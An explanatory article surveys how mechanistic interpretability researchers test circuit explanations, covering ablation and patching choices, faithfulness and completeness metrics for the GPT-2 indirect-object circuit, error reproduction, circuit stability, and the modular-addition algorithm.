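# How interpretability researchers decide that a mechanistic explanation is good enough

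## What a mechanistic explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but the rules the network follows come out of training as a long list of numbers. A mechanistic explanation is an account of how a network's internal parts and weights produce a given behaviour, such as how a language model predicts which bracket to close. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual work as reverse engineering. Researchers split the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. When a test fails, they change the split or the hypotheses and try again.

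Testing a network's outputs cannot replace this work. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks can give identical outputs while one uses a sound general method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers might be able to tell them apart by looking inside. But for most networks, no correct explanation is known, so researchers have nothing to check theirs against. They have to decide for themselves when it is good enough, and they do so in different ways.

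### One small network

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. They then cut one of these models down to the parts it needs for a single task, closing a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Python accepts single or double marks, but the two ends must match. What remained had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Researchers call such a subset of a network's components and connections a circuit.

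A transformer processes text as tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adds its results to the list. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every input. Weights are numbers fixed by training that set how strongly one activation feeds into another. Each of the 9 connections in the string-closing circuit is a single nonzero weight.

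A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The circuit uses two neurons, both in the first layer. The "quote detector" has a positive activation on an opening quotation mark, single or double. The "quote type classifier" has a positive activation on a double mark and a negative activation on a single one.

An attention head carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At each position it computes a query, compares the query with a key at every position so far, and takes in an average of the values stored there, weighted towards the positions whose keys match best. Here the detector supplies the key and the classifier supplies the value. Leaving out some detail, the head's output at the end of the string is

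o = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

where cₜ is the classifier's activation at position t and aₜ is the share of attention that position receives. The shares add up to one, and a position's share grows with the detector's activation there. Nearly all the attention therefore falls on the opening mark, and o comes out positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.

In its last step, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. A positive o raises the logit of the double mark relative to the single. Loss measures how poor the predictions are. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, averaged over many examples. For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability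 of about 86 per cent.

### Ablation and activation patching

An activation can carry information that the network never uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite language models that encode grammatical properties their task does not require. To find out whether an activation matters, researchers change it and see what happens to the output. Take these two unfinished lines of code:

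```
print("hello
print('hello
```

A model that has learned Python should finish the first with a double mark and the second with a single one.

Ablation replaces a component's output with another value. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Doing this to the classifier makes o zero, so the circuit no longer favours either mark. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs. Both lines then get the same average, so the circuit favours the same mark in both, whichever mark opened the string. Resampling uses the component's output on some other input, which is at least a value the network actually produces.

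The choice of stand-in can change the result. If a component's output is normally never near zero, zeroing it gives later layers an input that did not occur in training, and the damage may come mostly from that unfamiliar value rather than from the lost information. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that different projects used different stand-ins. They also report an argument that averages have the same fault as zeros, since both take a model too far from activations it could actually have. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, favour resampling for much the same reason. Gao and colleagues used averages and concede that these are an imperfect test.

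Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one chosen input into a run on another. For example, a researcher can run the model on the first line, save the classifier's activation at the opening mark, and paste it into a run on the second line. If the classifier encodes the type of the mark, the model should close the single-quoted string with a double mark. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on an ordinary dense model, one without the forced zeros, which they had linked to a sparse model with trained maps that translate activations between the two. Starting from a double-quoted string, they moved the sparse model's quote-type activation towards its single-quote value and used the maps to transfer the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply.

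Researchers score a patch by how much it changes a measure of the output, often the difference between the logits of the two candidate answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and shrink them elsewhere.

They also warn that the direction of copying matters. The first line is the clean input and the second is the corrupted one. Copying clean values into the corrupted run, which they call denoising, tests whether a part is enough to restore the clean answer. Copying corrupted values into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean answer depends on that part. Suppose a network gives the right answer whenever at least one of two parts is active. Noising either part alone changes nothing, because the other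 still produces the answer, and a researcher who stopped there would leave both out of the explanation. Denoising either one restores the answer. If the network instead needs both parts at once, noising either one destroys the answer, and denoising one alone fails to restore it.

### Three strengths of claim

Someone who has studied the string-closing circuit might claim only that two neurons and one attention head are the parts that matter. A stronger claim is that those parts carry out a particular algorithm, which marks where the string opened, records the type of quote, and fetches that type when the string has to close. An even stronger claim covers how the weights implement the algorithm, down to the sign and size of each of the nine connections. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar division between finding the responsible part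 of the network and interpreting it. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this order "where-then-what" and ask whether it leads to only one answer.

Ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Suppose that ablating the quote detector stops the model from closing strings correctly. The detector might mark where the string opened, or it might record which quote mark opened it, and ablation would do damage either way. Researchers can distinguish the two with a patch that copies the detector's activation from the single-quoted line into the double-quoted one. If the detector only marks the place, little should change, but if it records the type of quote mark, the answer should flip. Hu and colleagues ask for experiments of this sort, in which researchers first state the proposed operation and then work out which quantities an intervention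 should change and which it should not.

Researchers also have reason to be cautious about ablation results, because later components can partly make up for the loss of an attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured effect therefore combines the head's own contribution with the resulting changes in later components. Neuroscientists have seen a similar problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region involved in song disrupts singing immediately, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recover.

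A second circuit from Gao and colleagues shows that an explanation's predictions can depend on which algorithm it describes. The model must end a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the text so far, and a later head compares that average with a threshold. On short lists this gives the same answer as counting the open brackets, which would be a natural description of what the first head does. On a very long list the average falls, so the model should close a nested list with too few brackets, and it does. Dense models of similar ability fail in the same way. Gao and colleagues also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a code comment before a flat list. A list of the important parts alone would not have predicted either failure.

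Even good evidence for an algorithm does not show where or how a particular network implements it. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the components carrying it out changed. Weights also serve more than one task. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9, so an explanation of string closing does not cover the other 32.

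Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe single weights across all the text a model handles. They set one weight at a time to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. Then, on text that had not been used to write the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance this recovered. They also checked that restoring it everywhere else recovered little. On their strictest count, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models had a rule that passed, compared with 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain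 what it computes.

Published work does not always keep these claims apart. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers that use causal language. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its tests would identify a single causal account, and the papers repeatedly presented validation scores as if they were enough to identify one. The sample was small and hand-picked. A larger audit of thirty papers, with two human coders, had similar results, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

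### Why the work needs a stopping rule

A complete list of a network's weights doesn't explain how the network works, even though it describes the network perfectly and lets anyone reproduce every output exactly. A short list isn't much more helpful. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes one with 432 parameters that ARC still doesn't fully understand after substantial effort.

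A one-sentence summary has the opposite fault. "The model counts open brackets" is easy to read but false, as the long lists showed. A useful explanation needs more detail than that sentence and less than the list of weights, but nothing in the network itself determines how much.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, notes that the field does not yet have a common formal definition of a "mechanistic description", though it points to a recent proposal in causal terms. Informally, according to the survey, many researchers assume that activations hold the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms which people can to some degree understand. These assumptions don't settle when an explanation is good enough, and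 researchers also disagree about how much understanding they need.

In practice they rely on stopping rules, meaning the test, stated or implied, after which they call an explanation finished. Four are common:

- Behavioural match: the isolated circuit gives nearly the same outputs as the whole model.
- Partial weight evidence: some of the trained weights, read directly, have the values that the proposed algorithm needs.
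- A hand-built model: a network whose weights a person set by following the explanation does the same job as the trained one.
- A small unexplained residual: the explanation leaves little of the model's activations, outputs or performance unaccounted for.

These rules test different claims. A behavioural match is mainly evidence about which parts matter. A hand-built model shows that an algorithm can work, but it does not show whether the trained network uses it. Researchers can also satisfy more than one rule and still consider an explanation incomplete. ARC understood some of the weights in its 432-parameter network and built a more accurate network by hand, but it calls its explanation incomplete because it could not use that understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately.

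## Does the isolated circuit behave like the whole model?

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model and comparing the output with the full model's. The most studied example is a circuit for one grammatical task in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its discoverers reported in 2022 that it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. Other researchers have since tested the circuit in other ways, and the results depend heavily on the test.

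### The task and the 26 heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences like this one:

```
When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
```

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete the sentence with the indirect object, here "Mary", rather than the subject, "John", whose name appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. The correct name's average probability, however, was 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is 79.7 per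 cent, so published accuracies are not always comparable.

A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads implement this procedure, and they sorted those heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Position where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Just after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
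| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | End of the sentence | Steer the name movers away from the subject, "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | End of the sentence | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
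| Negative name mover | 2 | End of the sentence | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | End of the sentence | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. In path patching, researchers copy one head's activation from another run but let the change reach only the later parts they choose. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. When the change went straight to the logits, three heads near the end of the model, the name movers, caused large drops in the score. They then found the S-inhibition heads by patching the routes into the name movers' queries, and took further steps back to the heads that detect the repeated name.

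Wang and colleagues also tested what the name mover heads do by applying each head's weights directly to the activations at a name and checking which outputs this favoured. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Surprisingly, ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because backup heads began copying the name instead. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so could make spare heads useful, but they did not test the idea.

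### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over "ABC sentences", which follow the same templates but contain three different names. They averaged within each template to keep the grammar intact while removing the information about which name was the duplicate. They left the model's MLPs, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, running.

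Write D(M) for the full model's average logit difference and D(C) for the circuit's. The first criterion, faithfulness, asks for a small value of

|D(M) − D(C)|

The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the model's score.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical copies of a circuit, and either copy is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that includes only one copy is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that copy from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left while the model carries on as before. Completeness therefore asks that the circuit and the model stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

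|D(C without K) − D(M without K)|

should be small.

Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Removing a head that has a spare may change nothing, so the test allows the researcher to remove other heads first. For each head v there should be some set K for which

|D(C without K) − D(C without K and v)|

is large.

Each of the 26 heads made a difference of at least 1 per cent of the model's score, although some contributed very little. Completeness was harder to establish because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. Then they built subsets one head at a time, each time choosing the head that most increased the gap. This greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's score.

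"Interpretability in the Wild" tests a simpler circuit with about half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the 0.46 gap of the full 26-head circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the simpler circuit and the model was enough to show that the circuit was incomplete, but a researcher who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the missing heads.

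The explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it choose wrongly more often. Wang and colleagues tested this on prompts in which John and Mary go to the store, followed by the unfinished sentence "John gave a bottle of milk to". When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length does not explain the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

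They also acknowledged that they did not know what produces the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns, and that they had not studied the MLPs or the layer norms, which rescale activations. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. Most of the sets of heads found by the greedy search had no obvious meaning.

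### What the score depends on

Later studies often use a normalised score that also takes account of an empty circuit, meaning the model with all the candidate parts ablated:

F = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is an average logit difference or a similar measure. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty circuit, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model on average. A score above 1 means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the model does, so it is no better than a score of 1.

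The full model scores 3.56 and the circuit scores 3.10. If the empty circuit scored 0.20, F would be (3.10 − 0.20) / (3.56 − 0.20) = 2.90 / 3.36, or about 0.86. If the empty circuit scored 1.50, F would be 1.60 / 2.06, or about 0.78. F is lower in the second case because more of the same 3.10 was available without the circuit. The original 87 per cent is the value of F when the empty circuit scores zero.

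The ablation method can change the score much more. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the ablation method. A researcher has to decide, among other things, whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, what to substitute for the ablated values, and whether to treat each position in the sentence separately. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two alike.

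Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Substituting values from single ABC sentences gave lower scores than substituting averages, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ignoring the positions also lowered the scores. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues tested the circuit as described, the median score was well over 100 per cent.

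The score also depended on the data. It was higher for sentences that name the subject first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", than for those that name the indirect object first. It rose steadily with the number of ABC sentences used to compute each average. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

None of these options is obviously wrong, and some of them test different claims. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so the correct circuit should be known. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resampling from another input puts the same information back, so the circuit can leave the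 connection out. Conmy and colleagues had earlier scored three automated discovery methods against the zero-ablation circuit, even though the methods used resampling. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resampling circuit and had all three ablate connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, what should replace the activations outside the circuit also depends on the question. A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all should replace them with zeros. If the question is only how GPT-2 chooses between two names, the researcher should use average activations, which preserve the information that a name comes next.

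### When the average hides the individual prompts

Miller and colleagues also found that the order of averaging changes the result. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first, then dividing the circuit's average by the model's, gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gave substantially lower scores on the IOI data than averaging the percentages.

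The circuit's score on single prompts ranged from below zero to tens of thousands of per cent, and even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. An average near 100 per cent can therefore combine prompts where the circuit overshoots with others where it falls short.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are largely harmless. They measured how much a model's output changes when a sentence changes, and what fraction of that change the circuit reproduces. The worst scores came from prompts where the full model's output barely changed, so the score divided by a number close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

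This is a good reason to ignore a score of 20,000 per cent, but it does not show that the circuit and the model choose the same answer. When the model only slightly prefers one name, a small gap can reverse the choice. To find out whether that happens, researchers have to compare the answers prompt by prompt, or at least use a test that does not involve a ratio.

### Formal tests on six circuits

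Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal criteria into statistical tests. They applied these tests to two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. Of these four, the IOI circuit and a "greater-than" circuit were in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two circuits were in much smaller models. One repeats a sequence that has appeared before (induction), and the other fills in a variable name in a Python docstring.

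The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the full model. If the two are equivalent, each should win about half the time, so the circuit passes if it wins between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. Because the test ignores the size of each win, a circuit that always scores slightly lower than the model fails, while one that often scores far above or far below it can pass.

In the independence test, researchers remove the circuit and compare the remaining model's scores with the full model's. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the two sets of scores should be statistically independent.

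To test minimality, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one of the new connections. They repeated this many times to learn how much effect removing an irrelevant connection typically has. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than this typical amount.

The compiled circuits passed all three tests (equivalence, independence and minimality). The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often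 it would miss a real one.

They also compared each circuit with random ones, which is a much easier test to pass. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. So the heads that Wang and colleagues found are far from arbitrary, even though the circuit isn't equivalent to the model and includes unnecessary parts.

Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by, although researchers often use that damage to argue that a circuit matters. When the replacement values came from altered sentences, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model.

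### Does the circuit make the same mistakes?

GPT-2 small gets the IOI task wrong less than 1 per cent of the time when researchers compare only the two names. A circuit could fail to reproduce any of those errors with little effect on its average score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues therefore scored the right and wrong answers separately in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026). They ran the model on 100,000 test sentences and found 884 errors. They then measured how often a circuit chose the same name as the model, first across all the errors and then across a sample of 10,000 correct answers.

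They tested Wang and colleagues' original circuit and three sets of circuits from automated methods. ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. With averages as the replacement values, the results were:

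| Circuit | Size | F | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The original circuit scored higher here than the 87 per cent reported in 2022, perhaps partly because Zhang and colleagues averaged over more ABC sentences. But it reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the model's errors and gave the correct name on the rest. The overall agreement rate barely reflects this, because a rule that always chose the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1 per cent of the test sentences while reproducing none of its errors.

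The circuit may match fewer of the model's errors than its correct answers because the errors are close calls, where any small disturbance changes the answer. To check, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers on which the model's preference was about equally weak. On these pairs, the original circuit still matched 94.9 per cent of the correct answers and only 14.8 per cent of the errors. Close calls therefore explain little of the difference for IOI, though they explained more of it on some multiple-choice science questions in larger models.

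The automated methods may also have had too few errors to learn from, since only 135 of the 13,000 sentences used for discovery produced errors. In a follow-up with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight. The share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. Replacing the averages with values from single ABC sentences led to a similar trade-off for the original circuit, which reproduced 40.6 per cent of the errors but matched only 91.2 per cent of the correct answers. F dropped to 0.644.

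The gap does not appear on the docstring task, where the model is wrong about a third of the time. An EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4 per cent of the model's errors on that task and 65.6 per cent of its correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues put some of the omitted heads back into the original IOI circuit to find out what it was missing. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a particular head at a particular position, and added 63. The original circuit has 26 such entries, so the extended one is more than three times as large. The full model made 225 errors on 26,000 new sentences. The extended circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of them, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original, but agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent. It therefore reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers.

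The extended circuit reproduces more errors partly because it contains more of the model, but size does not account for most of the improvement. Random extensions with a matching structure reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the subject's name reproduced only 20.4 per cent, with the same drop in correct answers. On a further 5,200 sentences, the extended circuit's agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, exceeding the 0.5-point limit that Zhang and colleagues had set.

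Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given. In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, and the text ends with "Courtney gave a bone to". The answer should be Sara, but GPT-2 small prefers Courtney. In the 137 newly reproduced errors, Zhang and colleagues replaced the heads' information about the object with what those heads would have carried if the object had been "snack". This corrected the answer in 107 cases, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed. The object therefore seems to affect how well the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the subject.

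The three-step procedure at the start of this section gives the object no role. It describes how the model usually gets the answer right, but on these sentences the model is also doing something else. The original circuit is still good enough for someone who only wants to know which heads matter most for choosing the correct name, but it can't explain why the model fails, because it usually gives the right answer on the sentences where the model fails.

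### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, and automated methods use it to search for them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) examined how often faithfulness favors the wrong circuit. The study compared pairs of circuits of equal size. It measured each circuit's faithfulness as how close its output probabilities were to the model's. On separate prompts, it then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model, including when the model was wrong. For the greater-than task, this second measure counted valid years instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness scores lower on the second measure.

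Researchers first tested faithfulness on pairs of circuits made by editing published ones, swapping some parts for an equal number of others. For indirect object identification (IOI), faithfulness misranked 6.1 per cent of the pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, 24.7 per cent when they were averages and 19.5 per cent when they were zeros. The researchers then tested circuits from four automated methods, on four tasks in pretrained language models. With values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

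Choosing at random would misrank about half the pairs, so the score is still informative. Among the pairs misranked in that setting, the preferred circuit matched an average of only 0.9 to 2 percentage points fewer answers. The loss could be much larger with other ablations, and with zero ablation it averaged 15 points among misranked pairs of edited IOI circuits.

Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so those parts run under conditions that may never occur in the intact model. A circuit can score well because it works well with the replacement values, even if it is a worse match for the model. To test this, they restored the intact model's values at some of the excluded connections in 100 misranked pairs of circuits, using the same locations for both circuits in a pair. In 96 pairs, they found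 a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, and the correction held on new prompts.

They selected these pairs and tried up to 50 restorations on each, so 96 per cent is not an estimate for misrankings in general. "Better" also has a limited meaning here, because they measured the circuits' answers under ablation too, using values from other prompts. Still, the result supports their account of the cause. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the available groups of connections was enough.

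### Circuits that change with the prompts

The circuit that researchers find also depends on the prompts they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a published circuit as an estimate from a sample, much like an opinion poll result. They used bootstrap resampling, which means they drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, and used each set to search for a circuit. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

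Across three language models and three tasks, the average similarity between circuits was 0.561, equivalent to two circuits of 100 connections each sharing about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average of 0.799, or about 89 shared connections.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, and the standard deviation was often about half the mean. The faster approximations that most discovery methods rely on were even noisier. Changing the discovery method's settings could also produce almost entirely different circuits, but some of these circuits were poor. In one Llama model, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so we can learn little from them about how stable a good circuit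 would be.

Wu and colleagues found a stronger effect of wording. They extracted a separate circuit for each prompt instead of one for a whole set, and the circuits clustered by sentence template for IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement in two small language models. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. A circuit averaged over such templates may be a mixture of several circuits. In one case, a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular ones when Wu and colleagues applied it to a different sentence.

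They also examined the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, including on the string-closing task. Prompts with different wordings still had different circuits, even though these models have few connections. The overlap between those circuits grew as the models became sparser, but so did the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks, so the increase may only mean that each part of the model was used for more tasks.

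Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be worded in unlimited ways. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from a few templates and small models. Still, it is a reason to treat the IOI circuit as an explanation of how the model handles 15 templates until someone tests it on others.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial remedy. They delete examples at random from the set of prompts, run any discovery method on what remains, and repeat this many times. They then keep only the parts that the method selects consistently. From the results they can guarantee, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, that those parts would stay in the circuit after a limited number of changes to the prompts. That number is

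r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

where p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs in which a part must appear. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers any five additions, deletions or substitutions. On IOI and two other language tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections with equal or better accuracy. Five changes are few compared with a new template, though, and a part can be stable simply because all the prompts share the same wording.

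### What to check, and what remains open

A researcher who wants to claim that a circuit behaves like the whole model now has good reason to do the following:

- State what the circuit is supposed to do and choose an ablation that fits. If the circuit is a set of connections, ablate connections. If it specifies positions, respect them. Report every choice.
- Give the average scores of the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit along with F, and show the spread over single prompts, including the worst.
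- Report agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong, with the number of each, at several circuit sizes. Count an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer.
- Compare the circuit with random circuits and with a simpler one. Look for connections it does not need, and for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the model differently.
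- Before preferring one circuit to another, check that the ranking survives a different ablation.
- Repeat the search on resampled prompts, and test the circuit on templates that played no part in finding it. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, before calling a circuit stable.

A circuit could pass all of these checks and still contain much that nobody has explained. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. left every MLP running when they isolated the 26 heads, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs. A different circuit might also pass the same checks.

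Matching behaviour also does not establish what each part computes. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads seem to signal where the subject's name first appeared, which differs from the function earlier researchers had found for such heads. Wang and colleagues inferred this from patching experiments and attention patterns. They did not work out how the heads produce the signal, and they ran out of time to analyse the weights in detail, which would have tested their account more directly.

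## Can the algorithm be read off the weights? The case of modular addition

The standard test case for reading an algorithm off trained weights is a small network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13, and dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to P − 1, and has to output the remainder after dividing a + b by P, written (a + b) mod P. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons to do this for P = 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. For a long time it got those pairs right and most of the others wrong, and then its accuracy on the others rose to nearly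 100 per cent, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues said they could "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm it had learned. Four later studies have each changed part of their account.

### Adding numbers as angles

The algorithm places the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each number is 30 degrees further round than the one before, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding the angles gives 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, so the answer is 1.

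The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Two equations from school trigonometry turn the coordinates of two angles into the coordinates of their sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The cosine and sine for 10 are 0.5 and −0.87, and for 3 they are 0 and 1. The cosine of the sum is therefore 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of the point at 30 degrees. The calculation multiplies one activation by another, which weighted sums alone cannot do, so some nonlinear part of the network has to compute the products.

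The network then scores every possible answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

This step is easier because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each answer and the network can store them as weights. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the rest. In the clock example, the right answer, 1, scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

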